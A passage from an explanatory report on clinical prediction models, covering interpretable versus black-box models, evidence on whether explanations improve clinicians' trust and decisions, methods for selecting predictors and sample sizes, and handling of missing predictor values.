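| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models did about as well as the best black box on readmission and slightly better on pneumonia. The table does not include the 1990s neural networks. Those networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, so they were roughly level with the additive models. They had beaten it by 0.09 on the project's other dataset, for which Caruana and colleagues report no additive model.

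The simplest model was somewhat less accurate. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided continuous measurements into ranges, such as ages 64 to 68. When Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model the same ranges instead of exact values, its C statistic fell by about 0.01. A clinician who insists on a points score may therefore get slightly less accurate predictions than an additive model would give.

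The readmission model is interpretable only in a limited sense, because it has 4,456 terms and nobody will read them all. For individual patients, Caruana and colleagues listed the terms that raised the risk most. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top six terms were all drugs that suggested aggressive cancer treatment, and together they multiplied the odds of readmission by more than four. The list is accurate for the terms it includes, because they come from the model itself rather than a separate method. But it leaves out thousands of smaller terms, some of which may matter when added together.

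Tabular foundation models, a new kind of black box for tables, appeared after Rudin and Caruana and colleagues wrote. They are neural networks trained in advance on large collections of data, so they can be applied to a new table with little or no further training. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that one such model, TabPFN v2, outperformed all previous methods on datasets of up to 10,000 records. Another, TabICL, performs equally well and can handle 500,000 records. Many clinical datasets are this size, so choosing an interpretable model may now sometimes mean giving up accuracy.

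How much accuracy a less interpretable model adds depends on the prediction, and developers can measure it by fitting that model and an interpretable one to the same data. A gain of 0.01 in the C statistic would be small compared with the differences between hospitals. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model had C statistics from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues weigh six properties of models against each other, including interpretability, privacy and fairness, and find that the choice of model depends on clinical priorities.

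### Arguments for and against black boxes

Rudin objects that post hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful to a black-box model, because an explanation that reproduced the model perfectly would make it unnecessary. If the explanations agree with the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% to distrust. An explanation can also match the model's predictions while using different predictors. In the reoffending data Rudin discusses, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an explanation might attribute a prediction to race even if the model never used race.

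This objection applies more to methods that imitate the black box with a simpler model, such as LIME, than to SHAP, whose values add up to the actual prediction. But the fever example shows that models that work differently can still have identical SHAP values. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which is more accurate.

She also argues that black boxes make it hard to account for facts the model lacks. The junior doctor in Brisbane whose patient always had low blood pressure could discount its effect on the early warning score only by knowing how many points it had added. A doctor using a black box may know that the model leaves out the patient's usual blood pressure, but not how much to adjust the predicted risk.

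One argument for putting tested accuracy first is that doctors already use treatments they don't fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because removing more tissue seemed certain to prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Doctors' own judgement is often hard to inspect as well. On this view, hospitals that choose a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will miss diagnoses they could have made, and they should instead demand evidence that a model works for the particular decision they want to use it for.

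The comparison with drugs has limits, because new drugs normally go through trials before doctors can prescribe them, and few prediction models do. The pneumonia case also shows how a test of accuracy can miss a serious fault. If a hospital had run the model silently, its patients with asthma would still have gone to intensive care, and their low death rate would have confirmed the predictions. A trial in which the model decided whom to admit could have exposed the fault, but only by putting those patients at risk. Reading the model first is safer and cheaper, but it does not replace the trial, because a model with no strange terms may still fail to improve care.

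Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, share Rudin's doubts about post hoc explanations but do not reject black boxes. They argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to justify trust or reveal bias when doctors make decisions about individual patients. Knowing what influenced a prediction does not in itself give a doctor a reason to believe it. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough internal and external validation, and they warn against requiring explanations.

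*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate how a black-box model works. Human experts often explain a judgement differently from how they actually reached it, and scientists learn from simplified models that they know to be false. An explanation may help a doctor foresee how the prediction would change if the patient's test results were different. She can also use it to justify a decision to others, especially if she knows how the developers built and tested the model.

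Hatherley and colleagues cite some evidence against their own position that is hard to answer. In one study, post hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. An untrained model's predictions are worthless, so a sensible-looking explanation is not good evidence that a prediction is sound. In another study, participants reported about as much trust when given explanations that contained no information as when given genuine ones. Hatherley and colleagues reasonably reply that explanations can help with some problems of black boxes without solving all of them. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations help doctors make better decisions.

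### Do explanations increase trust?

Experiments can measure whether clinicians say they trust a model, whether they follow its advice and whether their decisions are correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use AI in 28 of 57 studies, but only 11 documented a favourable change in clinicians' behaviour. The review covered AI assistance in general, not only explanations, and many of the studies may not have measured behaviour.

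Clinicians often like a model's predictions to be explained. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP values increased their trust in a model for detecting abnormal heartbeats. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey measured only the cardiologists' opinions of the reports, so it cannot show whether the explanations would have changed a diagnosis.

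*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) describes interviews with cardiovascular professionals, most of whom found SHAP charts intuitive after a brief explanation. One admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Another approved of a chart because the most influential predictor was the one they had expected, NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart failure. This match gives the model face validity, but an inaccurate model could also rank NT-proBNP first.

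*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) summarises a systematic review in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could increase clinicians' trust. Explanations that were confusing or did not suit the task had no effect on trust or reduced it.

An accurate model can still produce poor explanations. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues built a model that classified MRI scans of a muscle disease with high accuracy, and showed its saliency maps to seven radiologists. The maps were not anatomically precise enough to be of much clinical use, so a radiologist who judged the model by them might have underrated its accuracy.

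In a study of HIV care, *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians wanted to know why the software had flagged a patient as high risk, but they mostly looked for an explanation when a prediction differed from what they expected. This saves time, but it would make them less likely to notice when they and the model had made the same mistake.

### Do explanations lead to better decisions?

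Relying more on a model improves decisions only if the model is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations made participants' decisions more accurate, but all the diagnostic advice in the experiment was correct. Even worthless explanations would have improved accuracy if they persuaded participants to agree with the advice. Researchers have to include some wrong advice to find out whether explanations help people detect errors.

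*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. Half of the participants also saw explanations that highlighted areas of the X-ray.

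Without AI, the participants were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how many percentage points this changed, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model did much more harm than the standard model did good, and explanations did not reliably prevent that harm. They reduced it by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have prevented more than half of the harm or slightly increased it. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations plainly showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so participants could in principle have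 rejected its predictions.

The experiment used written cases and image explanations, so the results may differ for real patients or for a chart of SHAP values. Half of the predictions came from a biased model, which is probably far more than in practice but should have given participants more chances to notice that something was wrong.

Other experiments with medical images have had mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. If the study had compared only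 the full system with no AI, the map might have appeared responsible for a gain that came almost entirely from the prediction.

Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment with a more favourable result. Radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black box's output alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, as explanations are supposed to help them do. The task may partly explain why this result differs from Jabbour and colleagues'. A map that highlights a supposed lesion shows a radiologist where to look, and she can check whether a lesion is there. Low bone density, by contrast, is a real finding, and clinicians have to work out that it should not count as evidence of pneumonia.

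*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, reports the same inconsistency. Explanations often increased trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but they occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. Clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. More experienced clinicians trusted AI less than junior colleagues did, which may be sensible on average because they have less to gain from it. But this general caution did not ensure that the recommendations they rejected were the incorrect ones.

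*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why trust, reliance and accuracy should be measured separately. The study tested AICare, a system that predicts the risk of death for patients on dialysis and of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. AICare shows how a patient's risk has changed over time, lists the most influential factors and adds a summary written by a language model. Sixteen kidney and obstetric clinicians each assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the record. Some used AICare first and others used it second.

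The clinicians gave AICare an average trust score of 5.2 out of 7. Their confidence in their own assessments rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5, and their mental workload fell from 47 to 42 on a 100-point scale. Both changes were statistically significant, but the time the clinicians took hardly changed.

Zhu and colleagues compared accuracy for only eight of the clinicians, all at one hospital. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5% (25 to 29 correct assessments out of 40), which could easily be due to chance. The five senior clinicians improved from 56% to 80%, while the three junior ones fell from 73% to 60% (11 to 9 correct assessments out of 15). These numbers are far too small to show that AICare helps senior clinicians or harms junior ones, but they do show that the increase in confidence is not evidence of better decisions.

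Recordings from 12 clinicians give some idea of how they relied on the system. Senior clinicians inspected individual points on the risk curve more than three times as often as junior ones and moved more often between the patient's history and current results. Some comments suggest that explanations can either prompt new ideas or reduce trust. One doctor said that the importance of sodium and a hormone called PTH had "opened up my thinking", while a senior colleague lost trust because the system emphasised a kidney marker, cystatin C, in a way that contradicted her medical knowledge. Neither reaction shows whether the prediction was right. Because the study compared the whole system with no AI, it cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the predictions.

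The participants in these experiments saw explanations for one patient at a time, and the clinicians using AICare spent about two minutes on each. The results are a reason not to rely on a busy doctor to catch a model's mistakes by looking at an explanation. None of the experiments tested what the researchers did in the pneumonia project, where they examined whole models before using one on patients. A few specialists with more time might still catch some mistakes before a hospital starts using a model, but they would need to see how the whole model works.

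## How should the predictors in a model be chosen?

Anyone who examines a model before a hospital uses it can start with its predictors, which are easier to judge than its formula. The final list is usually much shorter than the one the developers began with. *Evaluating variable selection methods for multivariable regression models* (Ullmann, Heinze and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 236 regression models for the course of covid-19, and the developers of 196 of them used the data to select predictors. Where the numbers of candidate and final predictors were both known, the median model started with 28 and ended with six. A clinician who finds a familiar predictor missing cannot tell from the formula whether the developers never considered it, could not measure it or dropped it after a statistical test.

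Statisticians disagree about how to narrow 28 candidate predictors to six. Royston, Moons and colleagues (2009), in *Developing a prognostic model*, found no consensus on the best method. But much of the guidance since then recommends that developers make as many decisions about predictors as they can before they look at how the candidates relate to the outcome.

### Drawing up the list

*Developing clinical prediction models*, the 2024 guide by Efthimiou and colleagues, advises developers to collect candidate predictors from earlier studies and from clinicians. It gives priority to known or suspected causes of the outcome, because a model based on them may work in more places. Smoking damages arteries everywhere, whereas a drug that doctors give mainly to high-risk patients predicts heart attacks only while they keep prescribing it that way. The guide also allows predictors that are not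 causes, since a strong association can still improve predictions. But these predictors carry a risk, as in the pneumonia data, where asthma predicted survival only because hospitals treated patients with asthma intensively.

Developers can then check each candidate on several points:

- Definition and reliability: different doctors should record the same value for the same patient, which the ASA class does not ensure. Measurement error also weakens a predictor.
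- Timing: the value must exist when the clinician needs the prediction. A sepsis model that uses antibiotics as a predictor fails this check if its purpose is to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis.
- Cost and availability: the developers should know who measures the predictor routinely, what it costs and how invasive it is. One index of mortality in people with HIV needs a liver fibrosis score that is not available in routine care in many of the places where HIV is most common.
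- Variation: a predictor that hardly differs between patients cannot separate them. If everyone in the data is between 25 and 45 and the risk changes little over that range, age can go.

Royston and colleagues add that practicality and face validity usually favour a simple, interpretable model in medicine. Their example is a score for nausea or vomiting after surgery:

log-odds = −2.28 + 1.27 if female + 0.65 if the patient has had motion sickness or nausea after surgery before + 0.72 if a non-smoker + 0.78 if the patient gets opioids after surgery

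A male smoker with none of the other predictors has a risk of 9%, and a woman with all of them has a risk of 76%. Four yes-or-no questions can therefore produce very different predictions, although this range does not show that the predictions are accurate. Royston and colleagues recommend simple models as practical advice, but they give no evidence that clinicians use such models more.

### Why not include every relevant predictor?

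The software has to estimate a weight for every predictor, and each estimate contains some chance error. A weak predictor may add more error than information. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, give a formula for the number of patients needed to keep overfitting small:

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S))

P is the number of candidate parameters, meaning all the weights the developers consider estimating. S is the expected shrinkage factor, the number by which the weights must be multiplied to suit new patients. Riley and colleagues recommend an S of at least 0.9, so that the weights are no more than about 10% too large. R² is the Cox-Snell measure of how much of the variation in outcomes the developers expect the model to explain. Its maximum for yes-or-no outcomes is well below 1, and is only 0.33 if 5%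 of patients have the outcome, for example.

With S = 0.9 and R² = 0.1, the logarithm is ln(1 − 0.111) = −0.1178. Developing the model therefore requires 1 / (0.1 × 0.1178), or about 85, patients per parameter. That is about 849 patients for 10 parameters and about 1,698 for 20.

Outcomes that are harder to predict require more data. Riley and colleagues apply the formula to pre-eclampsia, assuming that it affects 5% of pregnant women and expecting the model to have an R² of 0.05. The model then needs about 175 women per candidate parameter, or 5,249 for 30 parameters and about 3,500 for 20. Developers should also calculate how many patients they need to estimate the average risk precisely, to keep the average error of individual predictions small and to avoid overstating how well the model fits. They should then use the largest of all the resulting sample sizes.

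P includes the parameters of candidates that the developers later drop. If they test 28 candidates with one parameter each and keep six, they need about 2,380 patients at an R² of 0.1, rather than the 510 they would need for six candidates, because any of the 28 could have looked useful by chance. A tumour grade with three levels needs two parameters, and a curve for age needs at least two. Wyatt and Altman wanted developers to test all clinically relevant data, but every extra candidate raises the number of patients required.

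An older rule of thumb is to have ten outcome events per parameter. Riley and colleagues' method requires 8.75 in the pre-eclampsia example but 25.5 when R² is 0.1 and 30% of patients have the outcome. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) likewise calls rules of 10 to 20 events per predictor oversimplified.

Meeting the formula's target limits overfitting only on average, so an individual model can still be poor. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) simulated models developed with just enough patients to reach a median calibration slope of 0.9. The slope varied a lot from one sample to the next when there were few predictors. Requiring an 80% chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 considerably increased the number of patients needed for these small models, but made little difference to the number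 needed for models with 18 or more predictors.

Most developers do not meet even the original target. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, reviewed 119 logistic regression models published in July 2020. Only nine of the articles justified their sample size. The reviewers could calculate the required number for 94, and 69 of these (73%) had too few patients. The median C statistic was 0.83 in the studies that were too small and 0.84 in the others, so a clinician could not have identified the small studies from their reported discrimination.

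Riley and colleagues cite evidence that machine learning methods may need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, partly because they test many combinations of predictors.

### Shortening the list without looking at the outcome

Suppose developers have 20 candidate parameters but only 849 patients. With an expected R² of 0.1, that sample is enough for ten parameters. Efthimiou and colleagues suggest ranking the candidates by importance and including the most important first until all ten parameters are used. Developers can drop candidates with many missing values, unless they can estimate those values well from other data. They can also drop one of two predictors that measure nearly the same thing.

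Clinicians can help rank the candidate predictors. To prepare one analysis in *Development and Validation of a Clinical Prediction Rule*, a study of severe pain after back surgery, researchers rated the candidates on clinical relevance, earlier literature, missing values, how common they were and whether they duplicated each other. They asked the hospital's anaesthesiologists to judge clinical relevance.

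Riley and colleagues insist that developers narrow the list of candidate predictors without seeing each predictor's estimated effect. A developer who looks at the results for 20 predictors and drops the weakest ten has in effect tested all 20. A sample size calculation based on ten would no longer hold, and readers of the published article would have no way to tell.

A predictor can be powerful but too rare for developers to estimate its weight. A genetic mutation, for example, may greatly raise risk in the few patients who have it. Efthimiou and colleagues suggest either leaving the mutation out of the model or excluding the patients who have it, which restricts the model to people without the mutation.

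### Letting the data choose

Many developers shorten the list with statistical tests instead. In univariable screening, they test each candidate separately and keep those with a p value below a threshold, often 0.05. This can discard a useful predictor. In an invented study, nine of 36 patients with diabetes have a heart attack, as do 22 of 154 without it. The odds are 9/27 with diabetes and 22/132 without, so diabetes doubles them. The log odds ratio is about 0.7, the same as the weight in the invented heart-attack model from earlier, and its standard error is about 0.45. Dividing the log odds ratio by its standard error gives 1.56, which corresponds to a p value of about 0.12, so the developers drop diabetes.

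The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 4.9, which includes both no effect and a very large one, so the test did not show that diabetes is irrelevant. If the true log odds ratio is 0.7, about two in three studies of this size will drop diabetes. The rest will exaggerate its effect, with an average estimate of about 1.2, because only an estimate above 0.88 is statistically significant. Royston and colleagues call this selection bias, and it is worst for weak predictors in small datasets.

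A more lenient threshold would have kept diabetes, but it also lets in more irrelevant predictors. Of 20 irrelevant candidates, on average one will pass a threshold of 5% and about three will pass one of 15.7%.

Univariable screening also ignores how predictors relate to each other. In the heart-attack model, diabetes adds as much to the log-odds as 17.5 years of age. If the patients with diabetes at a clinic were about that much younger than the others, both groups would have similar rates of heart attack. Testing diabetes on its own would then show almost no association, even though diabetes doubles the odds for patients of the same age. Royston et al. and Efthimiou et al. both advise against excluding candidate predictors this way.

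Stepwise selection tests the predictors together. In backward elimination, developers start with all the candidates, remove the least significant one, refit the model and repeat until every remaining predictor passes the threshold. Forward selection starts with none and adds the best candidate at each step. Royston and colleagues prefer backward elimination, and *Variable selection methods for descriptive modeling* describes it as the most commonly applied classical method. Backward elimination can find a predictor whose effect appears only after adjusting for age, but it still drops real predictors by chance and exaggerates the effects of those it keeps.

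The opposite approach is to fit the full model with every candidate predictor that the developers specified in advance. No statistical test can then remove a predictor that clinicians expect, and selection cannot bias the weights. But the developers still have to decide which candidates to specify, and the model may need more data than they have or more inputs than a doctor will enter.

LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) estimates the weights and selects predictors in one step. Ordinary regression looks for the weights that fit the data best. LASSO subtracts a penalty from the measure of fit:

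penalty = λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

LASSO gives a predictor a nonzero weight only if doing so improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. In the simplest case, with a continuous outcome and uncorrelated predictors on the same scale, it moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.2, weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the third predictor drops out. Developers usually choose the strength of the penalty, λ, by cross-validation. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the weights instead. This shrinks the weights but removes no predictors, so developers can use it when they want to keep the full model.

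Efthimiou and colleagues recommend penalties of this kind for limiting overfitting, and prefer LASSO to stepwise methods for selecting predictors. But developers must estimate λ from the same data, and in a small sample that estimate can be far off. Riley and colleagues warn that the selection may also be unstable, so that LASSO might choose a different set and miss important predictors if the study were repeated with different patients. If a clinician asks why a predictor is missing, the only explanation may be that LASSO dropped it in this sample.

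Developers sometimes combine several methods of selecting predictors. *Risk factors and a predictive model for delayed extubation in children*, a study of heart surgery, used univariable screening, then LASSO, then backward elimination, and described this sequence as recommended in methodological guidelines. Efthimiou and colleagues advise against both univariable screening and backward elimination. When screening comes first, LASSO cannot select a predictor that the screening has removed.

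### How much does the method matter?

Researchers can test selection methods on simulated data, where they know which predictors affect the outcome. *A review and recommendations on variable selection methods in regression models* (2022) simulated studies of 100 patients with ten uncorrelated candidates, three of which affected a yes-or-no outcome. The table shows four of the methods. Adaptive LASSO reduces the penalty for predictors that look strong in a first analysis, best subset compares all combinations of candidates, and MCP uses a penalty that stops growing for large weights. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

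| Method | Real predictors kept | Irrelevant predictors kept | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 96% | 51% | 0.112 |
| Adaptive LASSO | 90% | 17% | 0.110 |
| Best subset | 85% | 16% | 0.111 |
| MCP | 85% | 8% | 0.109 |

The methods chose quite different predictors but predicted almost equally well. The LASSO models had 6.4 predictors on average, more than half of them irrelevant. These extra predictors did little harm to the predictions, but hospital staff would have to measure them. Accurate predictions are therefore poor evidence that every predictor in a model matters, or that an omitted one does not.

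*What is in the model?* (2025) found a similar trade-off for continuous outcomes. In small samples, LASSO tuned by cross-validation found more of the real predictors, while stepwise selection mostly returned a model with no predictors at all. But even at best, about 30% of the predictors LASSO selected were false, compared with 3% for stepwise selection. *Statistical inference after variable selection in Cox models* (2026) simulated survival data and found that the values of λ that gave the best predictions also selected many irrelevant predictors. Stricter values gave much smaller models and only slightly worse predictions.

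In real data, too, a few strong predictors can account for most of a model's performance. Royston and colleagues modelled death within a year in 347 patients with advanced kidney cancer. They began with 14 candidate predictors from earlier research and removed four with too many missing values. Two shorter models, produced by backward elimination, had almost the same C statistic as the full model. They measured performance in the development data, where larger models have an advantage, so the weak predictors would probably have added even less in new patients. They also note that the C statistic can miss meaningful differences between models.

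Comparisons of selection methods have their own bias. Ullmann and colleagues point out that many come from researchers proposing a new method, who often compare it with only one to three others and want it to win. Ullmann and colleagues published their plan for a more neutral comparison in advance, and disclosed that two of them had invented one of the methods. The study would test recommendations that Heinze and others had drawn from the earlier literature, their own experience and a small simulation. These depend on the number of events per candidate variable, where "events" means patients in the smaller outcome group:

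| Events per candidate variable | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| More than 25 | Selection can work, though the choice of weak predictors may still be unstable. A strict threshold such as 5% may be best. |
| More than 10, up to 25 | Selection may be unstable. Use LASSO or shrink the weights afterwards. In backward elimination, use a threshold of about 15.7%, not a stricter one. |
| 10 or fewer | Selection based on the data is generally not recommended. |

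Developers with little data have the strongest reason to shorten their list of predictors, but according to these recommendations they should do it using earlier research and clinical judgement, not the data. Experts can be wrong about what predicts an outcome, but their mistakes do not come from chance patterns in the same small dataset.

The kidney cancer study had 11 variables and 129 patients in the smaller group, those who survived the year. That is about 12 patients per variable, and at that ratio the recommendations would favour the more lenient of the two thresholds that Royston and colleagues tried.

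### Predictors that are rarely recorded

A predictor can improve a model in the development data but make it unusable in clinics that don't measure that predictor. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis, 44 of which (59%) used predictors that family practices and standard hospitals would probably not measure. An ordinary clinic would therefore need extra tests to use most of these models.

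Predictors that are rarely recorded also make models hard to check. Hueting, van Maaren and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of 87 clinical prediction models supporting clinical decisions*, tried to validate 922 published breast cancer models using the Dutch national cancer registry's records of 271,040 patients. They could test 87 (9%). For 262 models, the articles did not describe the calculation or its inputs well enough. Another 521 (57%) needed data that the registry lacked, most often race (89 models), genetic data (77), signs of tumour cells in lymph or blood vessels (56), marital status (54) and Ki67, a marker of how fast tumour cells divide (39).

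Dutch doctors might still be able to use some of those 521 models. Some hospitals may record a marker that never reaches the national registry, and in some cases the missing item was the outcome rather than a predictor. But a model that researchers cannot test in a registry of this size is unlikely to be validated in a large number of Dutch patients.

Common predictors do not guarantee accuracy either. Hueting and colleagues tested 87 models, and 46 had a C statistic below 0.7. Thirty-four of the 87 did worse on a version of the Brier score than giving every patient the average risk would.

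### Filling in missing values automatically

Software can impute (estimate) a missing value and calculate the risk anyway. The simplest method uses the average. Suppose nobody has recorded whether a 70-year-old has diabetes, and 20% of patients do. The heart-attack model then adds 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to the log-odds, which gives a risk of 11%. The correct prediction would be 18% with diabetes and 10% without, so the result is nearly right for the majority, who don't have diabetes, but much too low for those who do.

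*A computerised decision support system for cardiovascular risk management* (2019) describes a tool that displays heart and vascular risk in the patient record at Utrecht's university hospital. Its risk scores required some information that the records lacked, such as urine protein and hs-CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, so the developers filled in averages. A predictor filled in this way adds no information specific to the patient.

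A more advanced method estimates the missing value from the rest of the patient's record, such as age and other test results. In *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (2021), this gave a calibration slope of 1.01, compared with 0.92 for averages. Calibration got worse when the method had learned the relationships between predictors from a different group of patients, so a hospital may need to validate and update the imputation as well as the model. *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* recommends using imputed values only for a first indication of risk, not to replace the full calculation.

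Clinicians' comfort with a predicted risk seems to depend on which predictors are missing. In *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems*, Haitjema, Nijman and colleagues (2024) showed three invented cases to 17 Utrecht clinicians, 13 of whom completed the whole study. Each patient had a ten-year risk of around 15%, close to the usual threshold for treatment. The clinicians mostly found the imputed values realistic, but only 67% were comfortable with the predicted risk when blood pressure and hs-CRP were missing. This fell to 29% when cholesterol, hs-CRP and the time since the first cardiovascular event were missing, and to fewer than one in five when blood pressure, diabetes and the use of anti-clotting drugs were missing.

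In that last case, the software gave a probability that the patient had diabetes, which clinicians found hard to interpret. Yet after seeing the true values, 92% considered the difference in predicted risk acceptable. Even so, no more than 18% in any case would have used imputed values to choose a treatment, though most saw a use for them in teaching, informing patients or deciding on further tests.

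Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024), in *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, surveyed French trauma clinicians about predicting severe blood loss. Only 20 of the 55 respondents completed the survey. When the researchers replaced a missing haemoglobin result with the average, almost all of the 23 who answered said the average did not affect their decision. One explained that "each patient is unique". In practice, the clinicians preferred to estimate the value from the patient's condition, assume the worst or leave the score incomplete.

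One of the French clinicians wanted software to mark imputed values clearly and show how uncertain they were. When the Utrecht software showed the uncertainty, the clinicians generally became less comfortable with the prediction. They may have been right to, since the ranges were wide, but it means that imputing missing values and showing their uncertainty will not necessarily make a model with rarely recorded predictors more acceptable.

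The Utrecht clinicians usually wanted to measure a missing value instead, but not for every predictor. For the patient with missing cholesterol results, 93% would have measured cholesterol and only 13% hs-CRP, although the risk score uses both. Before fitting a model, developers could ask clinicians which tests they would order to complete the score. If hardly anyone would order a test, it would have to improve the predictions a great deal to justify including it.

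## When is leaving out a relevant predictor justified?

Developers leave out predictors that clinicians consider relevant for many reasons, some of them good. How much an omission worsens the predictions depends on how common the omitted trait is, how strongly it affects risk, how well it can be inferred from the other predictors and which decision the model is for.

### What a missing predictor does

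In a hypothetical hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have severe comorbidity, meaning serious illnesses besides the one that brought them in. Their risk of dying within a year is 30%, and the other 800 patients have a risk of 10%, so the hospital can expect 60 + 80 = 140 deaths. A model without comorbidity or any related predictor gives everyone a risk of 14%. This is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is less than half the true risk for patients with severe comorbidity and too high for everyone else.

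Other predictors can supply some of the missing information. Suppose that 160 of the 200 patients with severe comorbidity are over 80, compared with 40 of the other 800, and that age itself makes no difference to the risk. A model that uses only age then predicts 26% for patients over 80 and 11% for younger ones.

| Predictor in the model | Average predicted risk with severe comorbidity | C statistic | Net benefit at a 20% threshold |
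|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Age | 23% | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Comorbidity | 30% | 0.63 | 0.025 |

Age makes up for much of the missing information about comorbidity, but not for the 40 younger patients with severe comorbidity, whose predicted risk is 11% instead of 30%. Age would also help less in a hospital where comorbidity was less concentrated among older patients.

Of the columns, calibration within the affected group measures the loss most directly, but developers can check it only if they have comorbidity data for at least some patients. The C statistic is easy to misread because it rises by only 0.03 when comorbidity replaces age, even though the predicted risk of those 40 younger patients nearly triples.

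Net benefit shows whether the omission affects decisions. At a threshold of 20%, using comorbidity instead of age is equivalent to finding ten more patients per 1,000 who will die, without any extra false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, all three models lead the hospital to treat everyone, so leaving out comorbidity does not change who is treated.

A rare trait has little effect on these averages. If only ten of the 1,000 patients had severe comorbidity, a model that left it out would predict a risk of 10.2% for everyone, and adding it would raise the C statistic only from 0.50 to 0.51. But for each of those ten patients, the model without it would predict about a third of their true risk. Leaving out a weak predictor matters less, even for the patients who have it. If severe comorbidity raised the risk only from 13.75% to 15%, a prediction of 14% would be good enough for almost any decision.

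### PREDICT and comorbidity

PREDICT, the breast cancer calculator, has gained predictors several times. According to *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model*, the original 2010 version used age, tumour size and grade, the number of lymph nodes with cancer, oestrogen receptor status, and whether screening or symptoms led to the diagnosis. *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool* reports that the developers added HER2, a protein that some tumours overproduce, in 2012 and the growth marker Ki-67 in 2014. Version 2 replaced ranges of tumour size and node counts with exact values. According to *Validation of the postoperative prognostication tool PREDICT version 2.2 and 3.0*, version 3.0 added the year of diagnosis, smoking and progesterone receptor status, as well as the effects of radiotherapy.

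Some of these changes made little difference. In *Inclusion of KI67 significantly improves performance of the PREDICT prognostication and prediction model*, Wishart, Rakha and colleagues (2014) studied 1,274 women with oestrogen-receptor-positive cancer. Adding Ki-67 raised the number of events predicted within ten years from 196 to 204, compared with the 221 that occurred. Version 3.0 made a larger difference. In *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model including the benefits and harms of radiotherapy*, Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah (2024) report that it put 13% of 32,408 women in a different risk group from version 2.2, although the C statistic for ten-year breast cancer mortality rose only from 0.782 to 0.795.

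PREDICT still does not include comorbidity or gene-expression test results because, as Grootes and colleagues explain, the English cancer registry records neither. They expected the missing comorbidity data to reduce discrimination but not calibration. In the invented hospital, too, leaving out comorbidity does not affect overall calibration, but it makes the predictions wrong within each group.

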